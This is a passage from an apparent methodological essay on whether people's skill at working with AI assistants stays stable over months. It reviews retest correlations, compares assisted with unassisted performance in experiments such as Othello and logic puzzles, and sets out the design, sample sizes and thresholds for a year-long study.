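Two other studies measured the same people more than once, but neither retested how well they performed with AI.

In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) twice gave people the 13-item questionnaire that Verí describes, which covers checking AI output, wanting to understand how AI works and reflecting on its wider effects. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.70 for 92 people retested after one week (95% interval 0.58 to 0.79) and at 0.65 for another 122 retested after two weeks (0.53 to 0.74). A measure of absolute agreement gave the same figures, so people roughly kept their scores as well as their ranks.

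The small drop in the correlation from 0.70 to 0.65 could be due to chance or to a difference between the two samples. If the drop were real and the correlation kept falling by 7% a week, it would be about 0.11 after six months. If the correlation levelled off, it would still be 0.65. Two weeks of data aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

A person can also give consistent answers about their habits without being consistently good at using AI. In another of Lau and colleagues' studies, 191 people judged whether 12 statements in a chatbot interface were true. Some statements came with a useful link, while others had an irrelevant link, a broken one or none. Questionnaire scores explained only about 6% of the variation in accuracy, so they could stay the same while accuracy changed a great deal.

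Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *KOLAB*, recorded real work instead of asking about it. They had 50 professionals from 40 occupations, including an architect and a music producer, work on problems from their own jobs in two one-hour sessions. The participants used Claude and could add other AI tools. The researchers measured how unevenly each person's use of AI was spread over time, which they call burstiness:

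$$B = \frac{\sigma - \mu}{\sigma + \mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average time between consecutive interactions with the AI, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those times. Someone who uses the AI exactly every five minutes has a burstiness of −1. Someone whose gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 17 minutes has the same average gap but a burstiness of about 0.16.

The rank correlation between people's burstiness in the two sessions was 0.59, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.75 for 50 people. This is evidence of a consistent working rhythm, but the rhythm may come from the job. An architect who has to redraw a plan in separate software will have long gaps between questions in both sessions, whatever their personal style. To separate the effect of personal style from that of the job, researchers would need several people from each occupation.

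Burstiness isn't a measure of skill either. People with burstier sessions tended to work alone for longer before turning to the AI, which could reflect careful planning or reluctance to use it. Participants also rated the quality of their own output, giving it 4 or 5 out of 5 in about 85% of sessions. Because the ratings varied so little, they are of limited use for checking whether the same people did the best work both times.

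### How correlations fall with time

Researchers have much longer records for ordinary mental abilities. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 205 longitudinal studies of 87,408 people. For 20-year-olds retested after five years, the average correlation was 0.76. Correlations fell as the interval grew, but the decline flattened after about five years. The paper also cites the Scottish Mental Surveys, which tested children at age 11 and retested some of them in old age.

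| Measure | Interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire about critical thinking with AI | 1 week | 0.70 |
| Same questionnaire, different people | 2 weeks | 0.65 |
| Cognitive tests, from age 20 | 5 years | 0.76 |
| IQ, from age 11 | 59 years | 0.67 |
| IQ, from age 11 | 79 years | 0.54 |

People's answers about their AI habits were about as consistent after a week or two as IQ scores were after 59 years. Part of the difference may come from the instruments, since measurement error lowers retest correlations over any interval. The questionnaire's retest correlation is still below 0.80, which Breit and colleagues treat as the minimum for diagnostic decisions about individuals.

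If the correlation between AI skill scores at different times falls quickly at first and then levels off, the scores contain a part that fades and a part that lasts, and a short study will mostly measure the part that fades. We would need several retests at different intervals to find the level at which the correlation settles, if it does.

Skill with AI may be less stable than adults' intelligence. Breit and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of twin and adoption studies, in which genetic influences accounted for up to 75% of the stability of adults' cognitive abilities. Skill with a new tool probably depends more on recent practice. Children's cognitive abilities may be a better comparison. In the same analysis, correlations between scores six years apart rose from just above 0.2 in infancy to above 0.7 by age 12. While people are developing an ability, they improve at different speeds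 and overtake one another. Most chatbot users started only a few years ago, so their rankings may change more now than after everyone has had plenty of practice.

A correlation also reveals little about any one worker. Breit and colleagues point out that changes in an individual's score matter for placing that person in a suitable job or school, but that researchers rarely study such changes directly.

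### Changes in the person, the AI and the work

When a worker's score changes over several months, the worker may have learned or forgotten something, the AI may have changed, or the work may have become harder or easier. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in schools that use AI tutors, where it is hard to tell whether a student is learning or the system is merely getting better at appearing helpful. The paper also points out that a single estimate of a changing ability is out of date by the time anyone reports it.

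People can improve enough at a task to change a conclusion about AI assistance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes several waves of experiments in which people checked facts, some with AI assistance. Between the first wave and the third, unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the same evaluation set. The type of assistance that had worked best earlier then gave no statistically significant benefit (p = 0.647). An employer who measured people's skill with AI by how much they gained from it would have mistaken their improvement at fact-checking for a loss of that skill.

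The AI can't have caused the rise, because these raters worked without it. Practice is the most likely cause, but the figures describe the pool of raters as a whole and don't track individuals. If the least accurate raters had dropped out, the average would have risen without anyone improving.

People's performance can keep changing after a change in the AI they use. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) analyses chess data in which the AI's reliability shifted during the experiment. People's performance deteriorated, then partly recovered as they adapted. A firm that retests its workers the day after switching assistants may therefore record a larger drop than it would a month later. The framework's next step is to test people through more such shifts to estimate how reliably individuals differ in coping with them.

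Changes in the work can hide learning. Ikram and colleagues found that students' average habits stayed mostly flat from one assignment to the next, but the assignments changed as well. If later assignments were harder, students might have had to improve just to stay level.

In the following invented example, a firm's workers average 80% in March and 80% again in June, after the firm has changed both its assistant and the kind of work it does. The firm would normally see only the first and last rows. To find out what happened, it also tests the other combinations in June:

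| Month | Assistant | Work | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | old | old | 80% |
| June | old | old | 76% |
| June | new | old | 86% |
| June | old | new | 68% |
| June | new | new | 80% |

Comparing the first two rows isolates the change in the workers, because the assistant and the kind of work stay the same. The workers' average has fallen by 4 points, perhaps because they have lost some unassisted skill. For this comparison, the old assistant has to be a pinned model. The workers also need fresh tasks in June, or they may remember the answers. If half of them take set A in March and set B in June, and the other half do the reverse, a difference in difficulty between the sets won't look like a change in the workers.

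The workers may have learned something from the March test itself, such as which mistakes the assistant tends to make. The firm can estimate this effect by testing some similar workers for the first time in June. If the workers who took both tests do better than the first-time takers, practice on the test probably explains the difference.

The assistant's effect is the difference in scores between the old and new assistants in June, with workers assigned at random and the same kind of work. The new assistant raises scores by 10 points on the old work and 12 on the new. The work's effect is the difference in scores between old and new tasks in June, with one pinned assistant. The new work lowers scores by 8 points with the old assistant and 6 with the new one. Neither effect has a single correct figure, because the new assistant helps more with the new work. Averaging the two figures for each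 effect gives a gain of 11 points from the assistant and a loss of 7 from the work. Together with the 4-point loss from the workers, these leave the score unchanged.

If the workers spent the spring using the new assistant, their 4-point loss on the old one may only show that their habits had adapted to the new one. The firm could check this by keeping a randomly chosen group on the old assistant through the spring. If that group still scores 80% in June, the other workers have adapted to a different tool and probably have not lost a general skill.

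These comparisons work much better for groups than for individuals. If a worker has an 80% chance of success on each of 50 tasks, the difference between their scores on two such tests will have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points from chance alone, so a real loss of 4 points in one worker would be impossible to distinguish from chance.

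## Checking what assisted work shows about unassisted ability

A worker who gets 85% of her tasks right with an AI assistant might get 80% right without it, or 30%. Retesting her with the assistant won't show which, even if she scores 85% every time. The difference matters to a hospital that has to keep treating patients when its AI system goes down, though not to every employer.

### Effects with AI and effects of AI

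Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguished two ways a technology can change what people do. An effect *with* the technology occurs while they are using it, and an effect *of* the technology is what using it leaves behind when they work without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* uses the example of a metronome. A pianist may play more rhythmically while it ticks (an effect with it) or become a better player by practising with it (an effect of it).

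A firm deciding whether to buy an assistant for work that staff will always do with AI mostly needs to know the effects with AI, while a school deciding whether pupils should practise with AI needs to know the effects of AI. A decision about one person often depends on how well that person works without AI. If a nurse can't assess patients during an outage, the hospital has a problem whether or not using AI weakened the nurse's skills.

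Suppose a worker got 50% of her tasks right without AI when she joined a firm. After six months with an assistant, she gets 85% right with it and 60% without it. A similar worker who spent the six months practising without AI now gets 70% right. The first worker's score drops 25 points without the assistant, but her unassisted ability has risen 10 points since she joined. She would probably have learned more by practising without AI. An employer who saw only the drop from 85% to 60% might wrongly conclude that AI had eroded her skill.

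Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls the 25-point difference a tool-removal cost and warns that it does not measure lost skill or psychological dependence. He measures the effect of past AI use by comparing people's later unassisted results after different kinds of practice, as in the comparison between 60% and 70%.

### Does a lasting skill have to survive without the tool?

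Some writers reserve the term "durable capability" for what people can still do with less help from AI. Yan and Gašević (2026), in *Agentivism*, define it as capability that outlasts the interaction and that the learner can explain, adapt or transfer "with reduced dependence on the same AI support". They define it this way because AI can produce a correct answer or a fluent essay whether or not the user understands it, so success with AI is poor evidence of learning. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) adds the practical reason that AI systems change, fail and get replaced.

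Because the definition uses the word "reduced", a worker who needed AI for a whole report in March but only for its charts in June would have gained durable capability, even though she still uses AI.

The opposing view is that a skill still counts if it depends on a tool. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) holds that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". People don't consider surgeons less skilled for needing instruments, so it seems arbitrary to discount what a worker can do only with AI.

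The comparison has a limit, because a scalpel can't perform an operation by itself, whereas AI can sometimes do the worker's task alone. Switching the AI off is a crude but certain way to remove its contribution from the score. The score then also leaves out the worker's skill at using AI, so a test without AI can't replace a test with it.

The disagreement matters less if testers state what help they allow. *AI to Learn 2.0* requires them to specify the task, the permitted assistance and the timing, and allows calculators and ordinary reference works if the person still does the reasoning. Trattner similarly points out that checking a claim with web search and checking it without any sources are different capabilities, though both can be done without AI.

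### Predicting unassisted results from assisted ones

In the logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues measured how much assisted work overstates what people can do alone. They asked 124 US graduates to put six objects in order according to five rules. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with help available to some of them, then alone again.

Each solved puzzle earned one point. In the middle phase, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, or to lose 0.1 or 0.18 points each time they asked an AI for help. Each request revealed the correct place of one object. The "AI" was a simulation that never made a mistake, so differences between the groups couldn't come from the quality of its answers.

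| | No AI | Help for 0.18 points | Help for 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | none | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Gain in correct objects per minute, first to last phase | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the last phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

All three groups got better at the puzzles. The group with cheap help improved least, though the difference between it and the group without AI could be due to chance (p just under 0.10, one-sided). In the last phase, accuracy was about the same in every group, but the people who had had cheap help were slower. A test that counted only correct answers would have missed this difference.

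Wu and colleagues then used everyone's results in the middle phase to predict their results in the last one. The 49 people who had asked for help placed 0.22 fewer correct objects per minute than predicted, about 6% of their average of 3.42. The 75 who hadn't asked placed 0.15 more than predicted.

The same prediction formula was used for both groups, so its errors had to cancel out, which makes the overestimate look smaller than it would be in practice. An employer would more likely compare an assisted worker with people who had earned the same score unaided. By that comparison, those who had asked for help fell short by about 0.37 objects per minute, or 11%. This gap may partly reflect who chose to ask, since 33 of the 82 people who could get help never did, and they may have been better at the puzzles or keener to solve them.

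To estimate how much each person had learned, the researchers fitted a latent ability model, which in simplified form is

$$\theta_3 = \theta_1 + \delta, \qquad \delta = \alpha_0 + \alpha_\theta\theta_1 + \alpha_s S + e$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_3$ are unassisted ability in the first and last phases, inferred from accuracy and speed, and $\delta$ is the change between them. $S$ is the share of time in the middle phase that the person spent working before asking for help, and $e$ covers everything else. The model doesn't use assisted scores.

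The estimates were $\alpha_0 = 0.67$, $\alpha_\theta = -0.53$ and $\alpha_s = 0.125$. Someone with average initial ability who worked alone for an average amount of time therefore gained 0.67. Someone who worked alone for one standard deviation longer gained about 0.79, while someone who started one standard deviation above average in ability gained 0.14. The number of requests was unrelated to learning once the model accounted for initial ability.

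This suggests that thinking before asking matters more than how often people ask, but the evidence is weak. The interval for $\alpha_s$ ran from 0.002 to 0.246, and it included zero when Wu and colleagues added the price of help to the model. They also did not assign anyone to think for longer.

### Better with help, no better afterwards

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between assisted and unassisted results in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on 64 squares and flipping any opposing discs they trap, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Participants in the study finished partly played games against a computer that played optimally.

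In the first game, 111 people could consult GPT-5.5 and had to send it at least five messages. The researchers gave the model the best next move and allowed it to reveal the move on request. Another 100 people played without AI. Both groups then played two more games alone.

People who used AI finished the first game with an average of 27.26 discs, compared with 21.52 for those who didn't. In the later games, the people who had used AI averaged only 0.25 more discs than the others (interval −0.58 to 1.09), but they rated their success in those games higher, at 2.95 out of 7 compared with 2.51.

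Among the 97 AI users who completed every game, assisted and unassisted results had a correlation of −0.307. The table's threshold for doing well is 32 discs (an even board) with AI and 28.5 discs (the median) without it.

| | Did well alone | Did badly alone |
|---|---|---|
| Did well with AI | 11 | 18 |
| Did badly with AI | 45 | 23 |

Only 38% of those who did well with AI did well alone, compared with 66% of those who did badly with it. An employer looking for players who do well alone would have done better to choose at random than to pick those who did best with AI.

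### What could make the correlation negative

Lost skill is an unlikely explanation. The AI users did about as well in the later games as people who had never had AI, and the interval makes an average loss of more than about half a disc unlikely. The session took about 15 minutes, and Li and colleagues excluded skilled players, so most participants had little skill to lose.

More likely, the assisted score partly measured how willing people were to ask for the answer. Players who used a larger share of their messages to ask for a move tended to do better with AI (a correlation of 0.375) and worse alone (−0.222). One participant typed "where?!" and then "now?" four times, finishing the conversation in 68 seconds. This player got 33 discs with AI and averaged 24 without it. Another never asked for a move but asked about general principles, such as whether edge squares are usually better. That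 player got 19 discs with AI and then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study.

If asking for moves were the only link between the two scores, we would expect a correlation of about 0.375 × −0.222, or −0.08, which is much weaker than −0.307. But counting requests is a rough way to measure reliance, because players who proposed a move and asked whether it was good often got the answer too.

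People who ask AI for every move get less practice, so they could score lower later because they learned less, not because they lost any skill they already had. But the people who rely most on AI may also have been weaker to begin with. Suppose half of a firm's workers get 50% of tasks right alone, know that they are weak, and copy an assistant that is right 85% of the time. The other half get 70% right alone and 75% with the assistant, which they seldom consult. The weaker workers will have higher assisted scores, although AI hasn't changed anyone's skill.

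There is some evidence that people sort themselves this way. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) followed students learning to write mathematical proofs and found that those with more confidence in their own ability used a chatbot less. Among students with the same score on the previous exam, one extra point on the confidence scale was associated with 39% fewer messages. Heavier users tended to score lower on the next exam. The chatbot may have hurt their learning, but low confidence may also have reflected difficulties that the previous exam hadn't revealed.

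The choice of participants could also have produced the negative correlation in Othello. Li and colleagues excluded people who called themselves skilled or who confidently made the correct first move. Such players would probably have done well with or without AI. If one player in five had been an expert who scored two standard deviations above the other players' average in both conditions, the correlation would have been about +0.2.

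The games also differed in difficulty and time limit. Players had eight minutes for an expert puzzle with AI, then 90 seconds for each of two beginner puzzles alone. These differences would weaken a positive correlation but wouldn't normally turn it negative.

Li and colleagues found that their measures of earlier skill didn't explain why people who reasoned aloud to the assistant later did better alone. Those measures were a single unaided move, the player's confidence in it and a self-rating. None of them predicted success in the later games, even among people who never had AI, so differences in skill remain a possible explanation.

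To establish that people have lost a skill, a tester needs a result from before they used AI. In a colonoscopy study Trattner cites, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors had the skill to begin with, but something else that changed over the same period may have caused the drop, and the study had no comparison group to rule that out.

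### From clear harm to clear benefit

Other experiments have found effects in both directions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, subtitled *The Stock–Formation Gap*, reviews experiments that tested people without AI after they had practised or studied with it. These are some of the results, compared with people who had no AI unless the table notes otherwise:

| Participants | Kind of help | Later result without AI |
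|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 high-school maths students | GPT-4 without restrictions | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Students in the same experiment | GPT-4 that gave hints | No detectable difference |
| 64 programmers learning a new library | AI assistance | Quiz scores 17% lower |
| 120 students | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| 117 students writing essays | ChatGPT | No detectable difference in knowledge |
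| 211 students | AI assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| 968 adults practising empathic communication | AI that evaluated and guided their attempts | Improvement of 0.98 standard deviations |

We can't average these figures because their units differ. Fan also describes her review as narrative rather than systematic, so the table shows the range of effects but not how common each is.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports the positive result for 211 students. Students who studied without AI improved from 30.6% to 56.3% on a test, and access to AI while studying added another 7.2 percentage points. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so cheating may have contributed to their immediate gain.

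The delay before an unassisted test can make a large difference to the result. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, compared with 69% for those without, but retained less than the others 48 hours later. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that less educated participants kept part of their gain when the AI was taken away. But they were tested immediately after the assisted task, and the researchers don't treat the result as evidence of lasting skill.

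Fan thinks the effect probably depends on who does the thinking, but nobody has tested that directly. Three of the experiments she reviews randomly assigned the kind of help, such as hints or full answers. None randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves, and the kind of help doesn't determine that, since someone can use hints passively or check a full answer carefully. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), students who tried problems first, verified the AI's replies or corrected its mistakes scored higher on a later exam. But they chose to work that way, so they may already have been better students.

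Fan finds a lack of data linking a person's conversations with AI to that person's later results without it. AI companies have records of millions of conversations but no tests of what users learned. Experiments include such tests but cover about a thousand people at most. Two specialised platforms, one for adaptive learning and one for competitive programming, have both kinds of data because they test or rate their users anyway. For general-purpose assistants, Fan finds no study that links the two at a meaningful scale and measures both retention and success on new problems.

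She tried to make the connection herself with public data on 181 university students. They scored much higher on assignments, for which AI was available, than on supervised exams. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so she couldn't attribute the gap to AI. As a result, nobody knows whether everyday use of AI is raising or lowering people's unassisted ability overall.

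### A practical check

The simplest way for an employer to check one worker's unassisted ability is to give her a short set of new tasks, similar to those she does with AI, with the AI switched off. The test has to be supervised. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared maths problems that AI could easily solve with problems it couldn't. After ChatGPT's release, students' retention of the AI-solvable material fell on supervised tests, while their odds of answering those questions correctly on unsupervised tests rose by 85%. A take-home test meant to be done without AI could therefore show improvement while skill was declining.

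This check shows roughly what the worker can do alone on that day. With ten tasks, someone who would get 60% right in the long run will pass between four and eight about 90% of the time. Ten tasks are too few to reliably distinguish her from a colleague who would get 70% right, but she would pass two or fewer only about 1% of the time. The tester should also record how long she takes, because the harm from cheap help in the logic-puzzle experiment appeared in speed. A bad result doesn't show that AI caused the problem, because she may never have been able to do the tasks.

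The employer can also ask her to explain work she has already submitted, as Peh and colleagues do in their residue items. A good explanation shows that she understands the work and can defend it, but not that she could have produced it on her own. She might be a good choice for a job where the assistant is always available but a bad one for covering an outage.

*AI to Learn 2.0* treats a rehearsed account as weak evidence of understanding, a structured explanation of the central reasoning as better evidence, and successful use of that reasoning on a controlled task as better still. An employer should therefore change part of the task and see how the worker handles it. For example, asking someone who maintains a program to change its units can reveal whether she understands the conversion.

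Neither check shows that the ability will last. To find out whether it does, the employer has to test her again weeks or months later, with new tasks of similar difficulty and the same permitted aids. A good result is evidence that she kept the ability over that interval, though practice on the first test may have helped her.

If she does worse on the retest, the employer still can't blame the AI without knowing how similar workers would have done after practising without it. Even if workers who used AI score lower in a fair comparison with those who practised without it, they may still have improved since they started. If the difference between the groups isn't statistically significant, the study may have been too small to detect a real one.

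## Designing a study that could refute the stability claim

An employer who retests one worker after a few months learns about her, but not whether skill with AI lasts in general. The *Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* preprint comes closest to answering that question, but its long-term results come from board games, and its later tests of predictions about chatbot users changed the day, the task and the AI at once. If those predictions had failed, nobody could have told which change was responsible.

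A better study would test whether the people who do best with AI now are still among the best a year later, on other kinds of work and with other AI models. It would vary the time, the kind of work and the model separately.

### From a score to a decision

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats the use of a test score as a chain of four inferences: from what a person did to a score (scoring), from that score to how the person would do on similar tasks (generalization), from test tasks to real work (extrapolation), and from expected performance at work to an action such as hiring (decision).

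A test can pass the earlier steps and still be a poor basis for a decision. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, give the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that is reliable and strongly associated with the disease. By 2016, doctors no longer widely recommended it for screening, because it often gave high readings in men without cancer, and treating the cancers it found often didn't help.

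The table applies the chain to the worker who scored 85%. Its last column lists the evidence that Peh and colleagues report for the SIAA Standard, their own test of AI use.

| Inference | What the employer assumes | Evidence needed | Evidence for the SIAA Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The 85% reflects what the worker did | Low AI floors with real candidates, and markers who agree | Simulated copying and a few checks of the marking |
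| Generalization | She would do about as well on other tasks, with other AIs and in other months | Repeated tests of the same people under those conditions | Simulations showing that one task per skill is too few |
| Extrapolation | She works equally well with AI on the job | Comparison with supervisors' judgements | Tasks drawn from descriptions of real work |
| Decision | Hiring people with her score gives better results | A fair pass mark, and better results from those hired | A pass mark checked against simulated copiers |

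Peh and colleagues acknowledge that only the scoring and the choice of pass mark have any support so far, all of it from simulations. In those simulations, a single careless mistake could fail a candidate on the whole test when each skill had one task, but it averaged out when each skill had two shorter tasks. Peh and colleagues propose six follow-up studies, but none would retest the same people months later.

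Cook and Hatala advise researchers to list their assumptions before collecting data and to test the most doubtful ones first. The most doubtful assumptions behind the stability claim concern generalization.

### One complete design

Suppose researchers recruit 400 workers from several employers and test them at the start, after three months and after a year. Each round of testing takes two half-days, a week apart, and consists of 48 ten-minute tasks, 12 without AI and 36 with it. Equal numbers of tasks involve writing reports, analysing spreadsheets and supervising an agent that answers customers. For each kind of work, everyone uses two models whose versions stay fixed and the current version of a commercial assistant. The researchers rotate which tasks go with which AI, so that workers don't score lower with one AI just because its tasks were harder.

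At $25 an hour, participants' pay alone would cost $80,000 per wave, so it is tempting to leave parts out.

The three waves give gaps of three, nine and twelve months, which helps show whether correlations keep falling or level off. With only two waves, the researchers couldn't distinguish gradual change from day-to-day variation. Waves a few weeks apart would be too close together. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, argues that people may develop recurring strategies over several weeks, but that changes in ability should be studied over months or longer.

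The study needs several kinds of work, because if everyone did only spreadsheets, a high retest correlation could come from knowing spreadsheets. Riedl and Weidmann warn that their multiple-choice academic questions cover only a small part of real collaboration, and suggest studying creative group work, workflow planning and software development. Each kind of work also needs several tasks, because single items are noisy. When Lau and colleagues retested people on their questionnaire after two weeks, agreement was 0.65 for the total score but between 0.36 and 0.64 for individual questions.

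With the pinned models, a change in scores can't come from an update. Everyone has to use both, because a lasting skill with one model would otherwise look the same as a lasting skill with AI. Without the commercial assistant, the results might apply only to models that few people use by the end of the year. Testing professionals with several AIs is practical. *When AI performs, what remains?* lists an evaluation with 386 sessions in which researchers randomly paired professionals with five AI agents for occupational tasks. A year-long study, though, would have to bring the same people back.

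Without the unassisted tasks, researchers could mistake lasting differences in unassisted ability for a lasting skill with AI. They also need these tasks to interpret a bad result. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* uses trip-planning data to show that only a baseline on matching cases can distinguish low starting ability from a loss caused by the AI's failures. The unassisted tasks should come first in each session. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people who lost access to AI after using it for 10 to 15 minutes did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. Unassisted tasks placed straight after assisted ones would partly measure that temporary effect.

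Finally, the researchers need results from participants' jobs, such as supervisors' ratings of finished work and records of mistakes that reached customers. Without these results, the study could find a lasting skill at taking tests with AI that has little to do with work. Participants' confidence can't replace them, because it doesn't show whether the work got better. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave study of problem-solving with ChatGPT, people's confidence in their solutions was generally high and often rose, while their confidence in checking those solutions varied and sometimes fell.

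Supervisors must not see the test scores, which could influence their ratings. For studies of students, Fan recommends that researchers, not the instructors who assign grades, control the data, and that nobody use it for high-stakes decisions about individuals. Workers need the same protection, since people who think their jobs depend on the results may behave differently.

### How many people

A retest correlation from a sample is only an estimate. To find its uncertainty, statisticians transform the correlation $r$ into

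$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ people. A correlation of 0.6 gives a $z$ of 0.693. With 50 people, the standard error is 0.146, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.407 to 0.979. Converting back to correlations gives an interval of 0.39 to 0.75.

| People tested twice | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
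| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.50 to 0.68 |
| 400 | 0.53 to 0.66 |

With 50 people, the researchers couldn't tell a fairly weak relationship from a strong one. Going from 200 people to 400 improves the precision of the estimate much less than going from 50 to 200, but the extra people leave room for some to drop out.

Even a study of 400 people would be too small to show whether using AI changes unassisted ability. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which takes thousands of participants. She also recommends choosing the sample size by simulating the whole study, including participants dropping out, participants using other tools, and models changing during the study.

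### Thresholds fixed in advance

If the year-long correlation is 0.45, one researcher could call it "moderately stable" and another could call the claim refuted, so they need to agree on a threshold before they see the data. Fan does something similar for research on AI and learning. For example, it would be evidence of harm if people who leave most of the thinking to AI later do worse without it, more delegation goes with worse results, and the pattern holds at other sites and in experiments.

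The right threshold depends on the decision. Suppose one job candidate scores one standard deviation higher than another. If scores a year apart correlate at 0.4, she has a 62% chance of still being ahead after a year, which isn't much better than a coin toss. No rule dictates the thresholds below, but they are reasonable:

| Use of the scores | Minimum correlation over a year | Chance that the higher scorer is still ahead |
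|---|---|---|
| Comparing group averages | 0.4 | 62% |
| Choosing who gets extra training | 0.6 | 70% |
| Hiring | 0.8 | 83% |

A study of group averages can use a lower threshold for stability because individual changes largely cancel out. Suppose a firm randomly chooses 200 workers for training and compares them with 200 others on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1 point, so a 4-point benefit would be easy to detect even if the workers' ranks changed from year to year.

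A clinic that lets nurses use AI to assess patients needs a threshold for level instead. It could require that fewer than 5% of nurses who pass the test would fail a retest a year later. By the formula used for AI floors, the clinic would need to retest at least 59 nurses and see no failures to show this with 95% confidence.

Researchers also need a rule for uncertain results. They could count a claim as supported if the whole confidence interval lies above the threshold, refuted if it all lies below, and undecided otherwise. With 50 people, a correlation of 0.6 would refute a claim that needs at least 0.8, because the interval's upper end is 0.75. It would narrowly leave a claim that needs at least 0.4 undecided, but the same correlation with 200 people would comfortably support that claim.

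The hiring threshold should apply to the uncorrected scores, since the employer will use those. To find out whether the skill itself lasts, researchers have to correct for measurement error. If the scores in both waves have a reliability of 0.75, a correlation of 0.6 between waves implies that the underlying skill correlates at 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. The same test couldn't meet the hiring threshold even if skill never changed, because its scores would correlate at only 0.75. By Peh and colleagues' formula, raising the reliability from 0.75 to 0.9 takes three times as many tasks.

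Three kinds of work and three AIs give each person nine scores per wave, so there are 81 correlations between the first wave and the last. Researchers who picked the highest one afterwards could make almost any skill look stable, so they should name their main result in advance. A demanding choice is the average of the 36 correlations in which both the kind of work and the AI differ, corrected for measurement error. Its confidence interval would be wider than the simple formula gives, because each of the nine scores comes from only four tasks.

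### What each result would mean

| Result | What it would mean | What to rule out first |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks hold across models and waves | People differ in a lasting and fairly general skill with AI | Lasting differences in unassisted ability |
| Ranks hold only with a pinned model | The skill belongs to a particular AI, and employers should retest after every update | Other models doing so much alone that scores barely separate people |
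| Ranks hold only within one kind of work | A worker can be good at spreadsheets with AI, but "good with AI" is too broad | Tasks in the other kinds of work that were too easy or too few |
| Average scores hold but ranks do not | A firm can predict its overall output but not who will do best | A high AI floor that gives everyone similar scores |
| Nothing holds | The claim is false for these people over a year | An unreliable test, or changes in difficulty or marking |

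A study can refute the stability claim only if its scores are consistent within each wave. Suppose the first and last waves correlate at only 0.2. If scores from the two half-days within a wave correlate at 0.8, people's standing has changed between the first and last waves. If the half-day scores also correlate at 0.2, the test never measured anything consistently, and its results are not evidence about whether skill lasts.

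Even the most favourable result wouldn't justify using the test for hiring. If the unassisted tasks alone predict supervisors' ratings just as well, the employer can save money by dropping the AI tasks. Verí concludes that existing measures of skill with AI do not establish a pass mark for the workplace, so researchers would have to work one out from results on the job.

### Dropout, practice and changing models

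If a fifth of the remaining participants leave before each later wave, 256 of the 400 will finish. A correlation of 0.6 would then have a confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.67, which is still fairly precise.

Who drops out of the study matters more than how many do. If everyone in the lowest-scoring third dropped out after the first wave, a correlation of 0.6 between waves would fall to about 0.46, even if nobody's skill had become less stable. The remaining people would be more alike, so small changes would alter their ranks more. The researchers should keep testing people who change jobs, and compare the first scores of people who dropped out with those of people who stayed.

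Participants who finish the study will have done 144 tasks and will probably have become better at taking the test, which could hide a loss of skill. Each wave therefore needs new tasks, and each wave after the first also needs about 100 first-time participants for comparison.

A company may withdraw a pinned commercial model halfway through the year, which would prevent the researchers from repeating the original conditions. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy of the published parameters, though the researchers also have to preserve the software, settings and instructions. If the open-weight models are much weaker than the assistants people use at work, skill with them may be a poor guide to skill on the job. Results with the commercial assistant would help show whether this is true.

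If an AI marks the work, its version should also stay fixed throughout the study. Peh and colleagues recommend a marker from a different model family than the AI being tested, to avoid a marker favouring its own text. If the three AIs in this design come from three families, the marker should come from a fourth. At the end of the year, people should re-mark some work from the first wave to check that marking standards haven't shifted.

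Newer versions of the commercial assistant will be able to do some tasks alone, so the researchers have to repeat the floor checks before each wave. If a quarter of the tasks become unusable between waves, they would need to start with about 22 to have 12 left for the last wave. Removing tasks also changes what the test measures, because the remaining tasks are increasingly the ones the newest AI does badly. The tasks with pinned models are therefore better for comparisons over the year.

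### What cheaper studies can settle

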